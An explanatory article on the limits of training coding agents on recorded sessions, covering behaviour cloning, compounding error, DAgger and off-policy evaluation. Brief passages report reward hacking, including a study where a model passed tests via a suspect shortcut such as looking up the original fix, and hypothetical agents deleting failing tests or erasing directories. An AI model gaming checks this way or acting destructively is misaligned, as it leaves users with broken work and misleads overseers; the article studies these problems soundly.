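# The limits of offline feedback in training coding agents

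## What is offline feedback for a coding agent?

A coding agent is a system in which a large language model uses tools to work on a programming task. It searches a repository (a software project's files and their change history), edits code, runs commands and reads the results. Developers train such agents partly on records of past sessions. A test suite, a second model or the person who requested the work scores or comments on a session, and the developers then adjust the model to make well-scored behaviour more likely. Feedback is offline when it applies to sessions already recorded and the developers update the model before the agent takes any new action.

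Recordings are easy to reuse, and training on them doesn't put anyone's repository at risk. But a recording contains only what happened when the agent that made it acted. A newly trained agent acts differently, and the recordings don't include how its tools, the repository and the user would respond to actions that aren't in the data.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program sends the model the user's request and standing instructions. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The program runs the call, appends the output to the text so far and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final message. In a typical repair, the agent finds the relevant files, reads them, edits the code, runs the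 tests and revises its changes.

*daVinci-Dev* (2026), a paper on training models for software engineering, puts the loop into two expressions:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a \mid h_{t-1}, q), \qquad o_t \sim \mathrm{Obs}(a_t, \mathcal{R})$$

Here $q$ is the task description, $\mathcal{R}$ the state of the repository, $a_t$ the action at step $t$, $o_t$ the resulting observation, and $h_{t-1}$ the list of all earlier actions and observations. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the agent's rule for choosing its next action given the session so far. In practice the policy is the model's current weights $\theta$, so every training update creates a new policy.

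A trajectory is the full record of one session: instructions, model outputs, tool calls and their results. Developers produce a new trajectory, called a rollout, by letting a policy act in an environment. AI Engineer, summarising a talk on Cursor's coding agent, describes a rollout as one attempt at a request. During training, developers can run several attempts from the same starting point. The reward is the number that training is meant to increase, such as 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.

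The state is everything that affects what happens next, including the session history the model sees and the condition of the repository and the machine. The model sees only part of the state. For example, a file the agent never opens is still part of it and can still break. The history the model sees may also differ from the transcript. Bolin explains that when a conversation exceeds a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute, which the model acts on from then on.

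### A thirty-turn session

The following session is invented, but its length is unremarkable. Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLogs*, counted 45.6 tool calls per session on average in a large collection of agent logs from the code-hosting site GitHub. A turn in the example is one pass through the loop: one model output and whatever comes back. (Usage varies. Bolin's "turn" runs from a user's message to the agent's final reply and can contain hundreds of tool calls.)

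A developer tells a coding agent that a billing program, which reads invoices from spreadsheets, puts invoices from the Madrid office in the wrong month. Madrid writes 3 April as 03/04, which the program reads as 4 March. In turns 1 to 10 the agent finds the date parser, reads it and runs the existing tests, which all pass. At turn 11 it writes a test that reproduces the bug. At turn 12 it makes the parser read the day first everywhere, and at turn 13 the new test passes but two tests for American invoices fail. In turns 14 to 22 the agent gives the parsing function an extra parameter for date order, updates the code that calls it and gets every test to pass. It reports back at turn 23. The developer tells it not to change that function's parameters and to use the office setting instead. The agent does so in turns 24 to 29, and the tests pass again. It sends its closing message at turn 30,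 and the developer replies, "Thanks, merging."

A month later, an accountant notices that days and months are swapped in invoices from a nightly import. The import job, which no test covers, has no office setting, so the revised code reads its American dates as day first whenever that gives a valid date.

| | What the log holds | What the log lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's actions | Every search, command and edit, in order | The other edits the agent might have made at turn 12, and their results |
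| The program's behaviour | Test output, including the two failures at turn 13 | Any run of the nightly import |
| The developer | The request, the objection after turn 23, the thanks | The reason for the objection |
| The aftermath | At best, a link to the merged change | The fault found a month later |

The developer might have objected because another team's service uses the same function and the two teams agreed in a meeting to leave it alone. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes this problem in tasks taken from GitHub, where the real requirements may depend on discussions held elsewhere, old project conventions or what the maintainers expect. A model trained only on the objection, without the reason, could wrongly learn to avoid new parameters in general.

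Real logs have a similar structure. The AgentLogs collection covers 635,886 sessions in 40,565 public repositories. Each session log contains the prompt, the model's reasoning text and every tool call with its arguments and result, but often omits the comment thread or instruction file that set the context. The collection does not include commits (saved changes to the code), and it does not link later events on a pull request (a proposed change that other developers review) to the session that produced it. Someone tracing the import fault back to turn 29 would have to reconstruct that link by hand.

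Logs can also miss whole sessions when developers give up. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had installed a logging tool that links sessions to commits. A model judge gave these sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average would drop to 58.6 if missing, abandoned sessions made up 20% of the true total and were scored at zero. The 20% is an assumption, and nobody knows the real share.

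### Records with and without execution

Some training data is formatted as an agent session even though no agent ran. *daVinci-Dev* is a useful example because it contains both this kind of data and data from sessions that an agent actually ran.

Its larger corpus, 68.6 billion tokens (word fragments, the units in which models process text), consists of reconstructions from GitHub pull requests. For each merged change, the researchers identified the files it touched, placed the contents of those files before the edits, and had a language model write summaries to serve as the reasoning in between. The result follows the order of a session, in which an agent locates files, reads them and then edits them. But it contains no test output in response to an edit, and because the researchers derived the list of files from the finished change, the search never leads to a wrong file. A reconstruction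 of the date-parsing session would include the parser and the final edits, but not the failures at turn 13 or the agent's recovery from them.

For the smaller corpus, which has 3.1 billion tokens, the researchers ran the model GLM-4.6 on real tasks in isolated copies of the repositories and recorded what the tools returned. About 18,500 of these trajectories ended with all tests passing, and about 55,500 did not.

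Training on the reconstructions helped most when executed runs were scarce, but it could not replace those runs. The researchers tested a 72-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues with tests. When they fine-tuned the model on a small public set of executed runs, prior training on the reconstructions raised its score from 38.0% to 46.4%. When they used their own larger set of passing runs, the same prior training raised the score only from 56.6% to 58.2%. Without later fine-tuning on executed runs, the models could work as agents only if their earlier training had also included executed runs.

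The test output in a log is real execution feedback, but on edits made by a different model from the one being trained. GLM-4.6 produced the runs in the 3.1-billion-token corpus, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced most of the runs in the small public set, while the model being trained came from the Qwen2.5 family.

### How a log becomes training data

The plainest method is imitation, or behaviour cloning, which trains the model to reproduce the actions in recorded expert trajectories. It minimises

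$$-\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, q),$$

a quantity that shrinks as the model assigns more probability to each recorded action. The date-parsing session contributes thirty terms. The mistaken edit at turn 12 counts for as much as the repair.

Developers therefore often filter trajectories by tests. In rejection sampling, they generate many trajectories and train only on those that pass a check. The date-parsing session would pass this filter even though it contains turn 12 and the import fault, because the check covers only the final code, not the individual steps that led to it.

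Preference learning uses comparisons. Given the same preceding text $x$, a preferred continuation $a^+$ and a worse one $a^-$, a common form of the method minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^- \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen earlier copy of the model, $\beta$ sets how strongly the comparison counts, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training raises the odds of the better continuation relative to the frozen copy. The developer's objection suggests such a pair, with the office-setting version above the extra-parameter version. In the log, though, the better version follows the objection and the worse one precedes it. To get a fair comparison, someone has to set both after the same history. Zhou, Hu and colleagues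 (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey, describe a system called Agent-RLVR that obtains its pairs on purpose: the agent retries failed tasks with guidance, and the successful and unsuccessful attempts become the two sides. User replies can also serve as verdicts without any pairing, as in the Qwen Team's study of logged conversations.

A reward model is a second model that learns from scored trajectories to predict the scores of others. It can score them without running tests, but its errors enter the training signal.

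Offline reinforcement learning aims at the reward itself. The goal is to find the weights that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)],$$

the average reward $R$ over trajectories $\tau$ that the new policy would produce. The log contains trajectories that an old policy produced. Offline methods try to estimate the average from the old trajectories anyway, either by giving some of them more weight or by learning to predict how well an action will turn out.

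Whatever the method, the score usually comes from an automated check. Of the 108 methods that Zhou and colleagues classified, 99 used execution outcomes such as tests and builds, and 5 used human judgments.

### Two questions inside the word "offline"

People call data offline for two largely unrelated reasons. The data may have come from another policy or an older version of the one being trained (off-policy), rather than from the current version (on-policy). Or the agent may have produced the data in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computing environment where it cannot affect real systems, rather than while doing real work for people.

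| | Sandbox | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Another policy, or an older version | Recorded expert sessions, such as the GLM-4.6 runs | Recorded user sessions, such as AgentLogs and SWE-chat |
| The policy now in training | Fresh sandbox rollouts | Live training |

Real datasets fit these categories less neatly. Expert sessions can come from real work. Logs from GitHub's cloud agent belong under real use even though each session runs on a fresh, disposable machine, because a developer has asked for the work and the agent can open pull requests and reply to comments that real people read. It can also be unclear which model produced a session. In AgentLogs, Claude models account for 56.4% of the sessions and GPT models for 17.5%, while for 25.3% the record does not identify the model. A model trained on the whole collection therefore learns from a mixture of policies.

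Delay further blurs the line between offline and live feedback, because live systems also learn from logs, though only recent ones. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes live training at Cursor in which a full cycle of collecting user interactions, updating the model, checking it and releasing it takes about five hours. Sandbox rollouts are also recorded before a model is trained on them. Training on fresh rollouts or live interactions differs from a single pass over an archive because the updated policy produces the next batch, which then shows the effects of the update. How far the data lags behind the policy depends on how much training happens between batches.

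Zhou and colleagues distinguish when a system observes feedback from when it proposes a change, adopts it and reuses it. The feedback itself may also take time to appear. In the date-parsing session, the test failures arrive within seconds and the developer's objection perhaps within the hour. The import fault takes a month to show up, and updating the system faster would not have revealed it sooner. A system on a five-hour cycle could have released about 140 new versions in that time.

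### Four gaps

Four gaps separate a recorded session from what a newly trained agent will meet.

- Unfamiliar states. A new agent that edits a different file at turn 12 reaches a repository, and a session history, that the log does not contain. The usual name for this difference between training states and the states the agent reaches is covariate shift.
- Untried actions. From each state the log follows one path. Nobody knows from the log how the session would have gone if the agent had used the office setting at turn 12. Coverage is the extent to which the data contains the states and actions that the new policy will produce.
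- Responses of people and systems. The developer's objection answered one particular edit. A different edit would have drawn a different reply, or none, and other people may have changed the repository in the meantime.
- Imperfect rewards. Passing tests and a word of thanks are proxy rewards, measurable signals that stand in for what the user wants. The date-parsing session earned both and left the import broken. Training can also produce reward hacking, where an agent earns a high proxy reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

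Fresh sandbox rollouts directly address unfamiliar states and untried actions, because the current policy reaches its own states, tries its own actions and gets real tool output. Much of the trouble with people and rewards remains. Jackson and colleagues observe that a sandbox can reproduce a computer far more easily than the person directing the work. A test suite is also still a proxy, even when the rollouts are fresh. When the Qwen Team trained a model in sandboxes without monitoring its behaviour, the model passed the tests while using a suspect shortcut, such as looking up the original fix, in an average of 28.6% of attempts across three benchmarks.

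## Why can one mistake derail an agent trained on recorded sessions?

An agent trained by behaviour cloning learns what an expert did in the states the expert reached. One mistake can take the agent to a state that no recording contains. Its training prepares it less well for that state, so a second mistake becomes more likely, and the session can drift further from the recorded ones with each turn.

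Researchers studied this problem with cars and video games long before language models could edit code. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a person driving around a game track while a program records each screen image and the matching steering. A model that learned to predict the steering from the images soon drove off the road. The model was complex enough for the task, more training data did not help, and its errors on held-out recordings were close to its errors on the training data. The trouble appeared only when the model steered. A small error moved the car away from the middle of the road, where the images looked unlike those in the recordings, so the next steering decision was worse.

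A cloned coding agent can do well when developers compare its predictions with held-out expert sessions but still fail when it acts.

### What the training average leaves out

Write $\pi^*$ for the expert's policy and $d_\pi$ for the mix of states that a policy $\pi$ reaches over a session of $T$ steps. The loss $\ell(s,\pi)$ measures how badly $\pi$ predicts the expert's action in state $s$. Behaviour cloning picks

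$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi^*}}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big].$$

The subscript $s\sim d_{\pi^*}$ means that the average runs over the expert's states. But once the trained agent is at work, its errors depend on

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\hat\pi}}\big[\ell(s,\hat\pi)\big],$$

an average over the states that the agent reaches by its own actions. In this notation, covariate shift is the difference between $d_{\pi^*}$ and $d_{\hat\pi}$. A low value of the first average puts only a loose limit on the second.

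Developers can't minimise the second average using only a fixed log. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the only way to sample from $d_\pi$ in a complex environment is to run $\pi$. Each change to the policy also changes which states the average covers.

### How fast errors can grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the session's length. A simplified derivation gives the idea. Count 1 for every bad step and 0 for every good one. Suppose that the agent has a probability $\epsilon$ of making a mistake at each step while it is still on the expert's path, and that after the first mistake every remaining step is bad. A first mistake at step $t$ then spoils $T-t+1$ steps, including step $t$ itself.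 The probability that the first mistake falls at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{bad steps}] \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon\,(T-t+1) = \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 50$, the bound is 12.75 bad steps. It slightly overcounts, because the first mistake can fall at step $t$ only if there was none before it. If the chance of a mistake is independent at each step, the exact expectation is

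$$T-\frac{(1-\epsilon)\big(1-(1-\epsilon)^T\big)}{\epsilon},$$

or about 10.9. An agent that recovered immediately from every mistake would average 0.5.

| Steps in the session | Bound without recovery | Exact value without recovery | Immediate recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 12.75 | 10.9 | 0.5 |
| 80 | 32.4 | 25.3 | 0.8 |

All three rows assume a 1% error rate. The longest session is realistic for software work. *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that repair tasks can take up to about 80 turns.

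Published versions of the bound differ by small factors. In their lecture notes *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal (2025) count only the steps after the mistake, which gives 12.25 in the 50-step case. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell state the bound as $T^2\epsilon$, or 25. Their $\epsilon$ is an average over all the steps, so the mistakes can be concentrated at the start. An agent that goes wrong half the time at step 1 and never makes another new mistake has an average error rate of 1% over 50 steps. If nothing can repair the first mistake, it takes 25 bad steps on average.

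These are worst cases, and most of the growth comes from assuming that the agent never recovers. If each mistake caused five bad steps and then ended, the 50-step agent would expect at most 2.5 bad steps. Bagnell recommends treating $T$ as an effective horizon, the length of time over which one mistake can spread, instead of the number of decisions in the task. In coding, this horizon can be much shorter than the task, depending on the mistake. A missing bracket may last one turn, until the compiler reports it, while a wrong belief about which module contains a bug can last the whole session.

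### Mistakes that stay in the context

Restoring a file does not return a language-model agent to its earlier state. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's state at each turn as its observable history, which consists of the task prompt and all the actions and observations so far, including the agent's reasoning text.

Suppose that at turn 4 of the date-parsing session, the agent wrongly writes that the spreadsheet library is swapping days and months. At turn 5 it changes how the program loads the library, and several tests fail. At turn 6 it restores the file. The repository is now as it was before turn 5, but the history contains a false diagnosis, an edit, a page of test failures and a reversal. The model's next action depends on all of that text. A recording of an expert who went straight to the date parser would not show how to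 continue from such a history.

Lauffer and colleagues make the same point about coding agents, and they measured covariate shift growing over the course of a session. In one of their examples, a smaller model spent 29 turns failing to find a bug. The researchers then handed the session to a stronger model without telling it that another model had written the earlier turns. It found the bug, wrote and tested a fix, and solved the task. So an agent can recover from a long and misleading history, and whether a mistake persists depends partly on the model that continues from it.

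The same researchers also saw open-source models read files in small chunks over many nearly identical actions, sometimes until the session ran out of time. One plausible explanation is that each repetition adds another example to the text from which the model predicts its next action, although the paper doesn't isolate that cause. Shortening the history, as programs like Codex do when they replace a long conversation with a shorter substitute, may remove the false diagnosis, or it may keep the diagnosis and drop the test output that disproved it.

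### DAgger: corrections where the learner goes wrong

If the expert's recordings lack the states the learner reaches, developers can collect those states and ask the expert what to do in them. Ross and Bagnell proposed an early version of this that uses a separate policy for each step. Developers would train the policy for step 1 on ordinary recordings, run it for one step, let the expert take over, and train the policy for step 2 on what the expert did from there. Each policy then trains on the kind of state it will meet, but a 50-step task needs 50 policies, trained one after another.

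Ross and colleagues replaced this with a method that trains a single policy, called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's recorded trajectories.
2. Run that policy and save the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action to take in each of those states. The answers become training labels, while the learner's own actions determine where the session goes.
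4. Add the new pairs of states and answers to all the earlier data, and train the next policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat from step 2, then keep the policy that performs best on a validation set.

In the date-parsing example, the expert would now see the history with the false diagnosis and might answer, "Run the failing case and print the parsed date." The agent would then have a demonstration of how to recover from its own error. Ross and colleagues also let the expert take some of the actions in early rounds, because a weak first policy may spend its time in states that a better policy would never visit.

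One test of DAgger used Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a floating track that the kart could fall off. A human expert supplied the steering. With ordinary cloning, recording more laps did not improve the results, because the laps were nearly alike and contained few examples of recovering from mistakes. Bagnell puts the cloned policy at three to four failures per lap. With DAgger, which added one lap of data per round, the kart had stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

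In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that jumped over obstacles from a distance. The cloned player often got stuck against an obstacle, because the expert had never needed to escape from that position. DAgger collected those positions, and the player learned to get free. It travelled about 3,000 units on average, on stages roughly 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Letting the expert act part of the time early on worked slightly better than giving the learner full control throughout (3,030 against 2,980). Ross and colleagues suggest this is because a stuck player produces many almost identical examples. A coding agent that rereads one file for thirty turns would create the same problem for anyone labelling its states.

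DAgger helped less where actions had less effect on later inputs. In a handwriting task, the only input that depended on the model's own behaviour was its guess at the previous letter. Cloning, which trained on the correct previous letter, reached 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger reached 85.5%. Coding looks more like the games, since almost every action adds to the history or changes a file.

### When the cost grows only in line with the session

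The main guarantee for DAgger is

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1).$$

$J$ is the expected total cost of a session, and $O(1)$ is an amount that does not grow with $T$. The error $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest average loss that any single policy of the chosen type can achieve on the states the learners reached during the $N$ rounds. The factor $u$ measures recoverability as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With $T = 50$, $\epsilon_N = 0.01$ and $u = 3$, the middle term is 1.5 bad steps.

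Several conditions must hold for this growth to be linear in $T$. First, $u$ must not grow with session length. If one mistake ruins everything that follows, even if the expert takes over, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the growth becomes quadratic again. A single policy must also be able to imitate the expert well across all the collected states, or $\epsilon_N$ will be large. Finally, the training method must have no regret, meaning that its average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy chosen in hindsight.

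Ross and colleagues prove this guarantee for strongly convex losses, but the training loss of a neural network is generally not strongly convex. According to Bagnell, formal results exist only for simpler learners such as linear predictors, although experiments suggest that DAgger also works well with other learners. The guarantee requires the number of rounds to grow roughly with $uT$, even with unlimited data in each round, and the expert's share of the actions to fall towards zero. It then applies to at least one policy from the sequence, which may not be the last.

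Version control often makes $u$ small in software work, because a developer can compare an edited file with an earlier version and restore the earlier one with a single command. But $u$ measures how easily the expert recovers. A cloned agent can still get stuck in a fully reversible repository, like Mario beside the obstacle, if it didn't learn from the recordings how to recover. DAgger helps because the expert demonstrates the recovery from the learner's own states. Expert logs can also contain useful recoveries. The recorded date-parsing session includes the failing tests at turn 13 and the repair that followed, so deleting every unsuccessful step from such logs would remove some of the examples an agent most needs.

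Some actions have no undo command, such as deleting uncommitted work, sending an email, publishing a package or overwriting records in a live database. Duisterhof and colleagues compare a misstep on a flat field with one on a narrow ridge. The walker may stumble equally often on both, but a single stumble on the ridge can be fatal. When one mistake can do irreversible damage, DAgger gives a useful guarantee only if the error rate is extremely low.

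Counting disagreements with the expert can reward the wrong behaviour. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2014) gives the example of a driver beside a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert steers straight ahead, which is easy to imitate, so a learner that drives off immediately may agree with the expert on most steps. Similarly, a coding agent might erase a directory at turn 2, after which the expert's advice at every turn is to stop and report the loss. The paper's alternative, AggreVaTe, uses an estimate of the future harm from each action instead of counting every disagreement equally, so the step over the edge counts for more than the easy agreement that follows. This requires estimates for actions absent from the log, a separate problem that recorded rewards only partly solve.

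DAgger also requires an expert who can say what to do in new states and an environment where an unfinished policy can safely make mistakes, but an archive of past sessions provides neither.

### The case for plain cloning

The quadratic bound takes the error rate $\epsilon$ as given. A different analysis starts from the number of recorded sessions and is much more favourable to behaviour cloning. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) describes compounding error as benign when actions are discrete, meaning that it grows at most polynomially with the session's length. The paper credits Foster and colleagues (2024) with showing that training on the log loss can remove it in some situations. The discrete case applies to coding agents because they choose each token from a finite vocabulary.

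Behaviour cloning in a language model minimises the log loss, which is a sum of logarithms. Because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, minimising this loss makes the expert's entire sequence of actions more probable, rather than treating each action separately.

A simple case shows why the session's length can drop out. Suppose that the expert always takes the same action in a given state, that training selects from a finite set $\Pi$ of policies, and that one of them behaves exactly like the expert. That policy has a log loss of zero on the recordings, so training can always find a policy with zero loss. Now take any policy that, when it runs, departs from the expert at least once in a fraction $p$ of sessions. Its chance of fitting all $n$ independent recorded sessions perfectly is at most $(1-p)^n$, which is no more than $e^{-np}$. Allowing for every policy in the set,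 the selected policy satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$p \le \frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^*) \le R\,\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $R$ is the largest possible difference in total cost between two sessions, and the session length $T$ does not appear. If the only cost is failing the final tests, $R$ is 1 however long the session lasts. If the cost counts bad steps, $R$ can be as large as $T$, and growth is linear in $T$ rather than quadratic.

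This is compatible with the earlier derivation. A fixed 1% error rate per step gives a 39.5% chance of at least one mistake in 50 steps and a 63.4% chance in 100. But a longer recording also contains more expert decisions, which all train the same weights in a language model. In the simple case, $n$ sessions keep the chance $p$ of at least one mistake in a session below the same limit whatever their length, so the error rate per step has to fall as sessions get longer. If $p$ were 10%, the error rate would be about 0.2% per step over 50 steps and 0.1% over 100.

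In Bagnell's view, it is generally far too strict to assume that one available policy matches the expert. A small model may be unable to reproduce a larger one, and some experts act on information that the learner never receives. The Mario planner had access to the game's internal state and could simulate the future, while the learner worked from features of recent images. Similarly, the list of files to read in *daVinci-Dev*'s reconstructed sessions comes from the finished change, and no agent could always choose those files from the history alone.

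The game experiments show what can happen outside the conditions that favour cloning, so they do not refute the defence of it. Neither cloned player was trained with the log loss, the kart's steering was continuous, and the Mario expert had information that the learner lacked. Many practical systems may also fall outside the favourable conditions.

Randomness also weakens the result. Language models usually sample their outputs, so the same expert can take different actions from an identical history. The analysis then has to compare probability distributions over whole sessions, and the general guarantee improves with the square root of $n$ instead of with $n$. There is also no reliable figure for $\ln|\Pi|$ in a large neural network. If the logarithmic term in the simple case were 500, then 5,000 recorded sessions would limit departures to 10% of sessions, but 500 would give an uninformative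 limit of 100%.

The calculation may also be too pessimistic for ordinary coding errors, because it assumes that every departure from the expert's actions could cause the maximum loss. An agent that reads two files in the opposite order from the expert will often finish the task just as well. An agent that makes a bad edit, notices it and restores the file may lose only a few turns.

Irreversible actions matter because they can raise $R$. If $p$ is 2% and failed tasks are the only possible loss, cloning adds at most 0.02 failures per session on average. If a departure could destroy data worth as much as 1,000 failed tasks, that limit rises to the equivalent of 20 failures per session. Lowering it back to 0.02 by adding recordings would take 1,000 times as many sessions. A permission rule that stops the agent from deleting the data would lower $R$ directly.

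## What can recorded rewards say about actions that were never taken?

To improve on the agent that produced a log, developers need to know how other actions would have turned out. Off-policy evaluation estimates a new policy's average reward from sessions produced by a different policy. It can work well when the two policies behave similarly. As they diverge, the estimate increasingly depends on a few sessions, or on a model's predictions about sessions that never happened.

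### Reweighting recorded sessions

The basic method, importance sampling, gives extra weight to the recorded sessions that the new policy would produce more often than the old one did. For $n$ sessions with rewards $R_i$, the estimate is

$$\hat V(\pi_{\text{new}}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i R_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t^i \mid h_{t-1}^i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t^i \mid h_{t-1}^i)},$$

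where the history $h$ includes the task description. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial, derive the weight from the probability of a whole session. That probability multiplies the agent's chance of choosing each action by the environment's chance of giving each response. The environment's part is the same under both policies, so it cancels. Developers therefore don't need a model of the compiler or the test suite, as long as both go on behaving as they did in the log.

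They do need coverage. For every history that the new policy can reach,

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid h) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid h) > 0.$$

In words, the old policy must sometimes take any action that the new policy might take. Otherwise the log has no sessions to reweight.

The estimate can be poor even with coverage. Suppose the new policy is deterministic, and the old policy took the new policy's action with probability 0.8 at each of 30 turns. A recorded session then matches the new policy throughout with probability $0.8^{30}$, or about 0.00124. Out of 10,000 sessions, about 12 match, and each gets a weight of about 808. The rest get a weight of zero because each contains at least one action the new policy would not have taken.

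If 9 of the 12 matching sessions succeeded, the estimated success rate is $9 \times 808 / 10{,}000$, or 73%. But if the true rate is 75%, chance will produce 13 or more matching successes about one time in seven, and the estimate will be at least 105%. Developers can avoid estimates above 100% by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. That gives 9 out of 12, or 75%, with a standard error of about 12.5 percentage points. From the same 10,000 sessions, developers can measure the old policy's success rate to within half a point.

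| Turns | Matches in 10,000 sessions, 0.8 per turn | Weight of each | Matches in 10,000 sessions, 0.95 per turn | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,074 | 9.3 | 5,987 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 12 | 808 | 2,146 | 4.7 |
| 60 | 0.015 | 652,530 | 461 | 21.7 |

The growth in the table is typical of the method. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the squared error can grow as fast as $2^T$, where $T$ is the number of steps. Dividing by the sum of the weights doesn't prevent this, as *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) also shows.

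Two standard refinements of importance sampling help less with coding agents than elsewhere. The first drops later factors from the weight of an early reward, since an action at turn 20 can't change a reward that arrived at turn 5. This makes no difference when the only reward is a test result at the end. The second replaces the product with a single ratio that compares how often each policy reaches a given state. Levine and colleagues explain that this ratio never has a higher variance than the product, although computing it exactly is usually intractable. In a board game, many sequences of moves lead to the same position, so the ratio can pool them. But a language-model agent's state includes its whole history, so two sessions share a state only if they have been identical so far, and the ratio equals the product.

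A match probability of 0.8 per turn is also optimistic. An agent writes each action as a string of tokens, and the probability of the string is the product of the token probabilities. A 200-token edit whose every token has probability 0.99 has a probability of only 13%. Many of the alternative edits will have the same effect with slightly different wording, but someone has to decide which differences matter before treating them as the same action. The action probabilities from the model that produced the logs may also be missing, especially when that model is unknown, as it is for part of AgentLogs.

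The memory component of a coding agent shows how coverage can fail completely. *Feedback-Normalized Developer Memory for Reinforcement-Learning Coding Agents* (Iscan, 2026) describes a store of past fixes from which an agent retrieves the most relevant. A fixed ranking formula makes the live choice, while a learned ranker scores the same candidates in the background. The developer's feedback becomes a reward between −1 and 1, and the learned ranker can go live only if an off-policy estimate clears a set of thresholds. But the fixed formula always picks its own top candidate, so the log contains no rewards for the others. Suppose the learned ranker would choose that top candidate 60% of the time and the runner-up 40%. The plain estimate is 0.6 times the old average reward, and the version that divides by the sum of the weights equals the old average. Neither depends on how good the runner-up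 is. This problem follows from the paper's formulas. Iscan does not report it, but does rate live use of the learned ranker as unsupported by the paper's evidence.

### Letting a model fill the gaps

Developers can avoid huge importance weights by training a model to predict the missing rewards. Its predictions are stable for any action, including actions for which the recorded data contain no evidence.

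A value model predicts the total reward that will follow an action. It learns from the relation

$$Q(h_{t-1}, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_t + Q(h_t, a_{t+1})\,\big], \qquad a_{t+1} \sim \pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid h_t),$$

in which $r_t$ is the immediate reward. The log supplies $a_t$, $r_t$ and the next history. The new policy supplies $a_{t+1}$, which may be an action that nobody has recorded. The model then trains on its own guess about that action, and any error spreads back to earlier turns.

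Optimisation makes the errors worse because it favours actions whose value the model overestimates. Suppose an agent can choose among 10 untried edits, each with a 50% chance of success, and the model's estimates of those chances have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. On average, the highest of the 10 estimates is 0.81. With 100 edits it is 1.00, which predicts certain success for an edit that works half the time. An agent that trains on fresh sessions could try the edit and lower the estimate when it failed. Levine and colleagues identify the lack of this correction as one of the largest obstacles to offline reinforcement learning with value models.

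Reward models have the same weakness. If no recorded agent ever deleted a failing test, a reward model trained on the recordings has no example of how to score that action. It may rate the deletion highly because it has learned that sessions without failing tests score well.

A doubly robust estimate combines the two approaches by correcting the model's predictions with weighted rewards from the log. It is unbiased if either the old policy's probabilities or the model's predictions are correct. But once a recorded session takes an action that a deterministic new policy would not, its weight falls to zero and its later rewards can't correct the predictions. In the 30-turn example, the estimate for the last turns would depend almost entirely on the model.

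Extrapolation can also be right. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible replies, where the second is halfway between the other two in the model's features. Training on comparisons can raise the probability of the best reply even though it is missing from the log, because the preference between the recorded replies points toward it in those features. Something similar may happen when an agent learns from many repositories that small edits beat large ones and applies that pattern in a new repository. Levine and colleagues also cite a robot that learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 logged attempts, though further practice with the real arm still improved it considerably.

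### What each remedy gives up

The most common remedy is to keep the new policy close to the one that produced the log. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}}),$$

where the KL divergence measures how far the new policy's choices differ from the old ones, averaged over what the new policy does. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policies closer. As the table shows, closeness pays off quickly: at 30 turns, raising agreement from 0.8 to 0.95 per turn yields more than 170 times as many usable sessions. The price is improvement. If the old agent was poor, Levine and colleagues point out, every policy near it may be much worse than the best one that the data could support.

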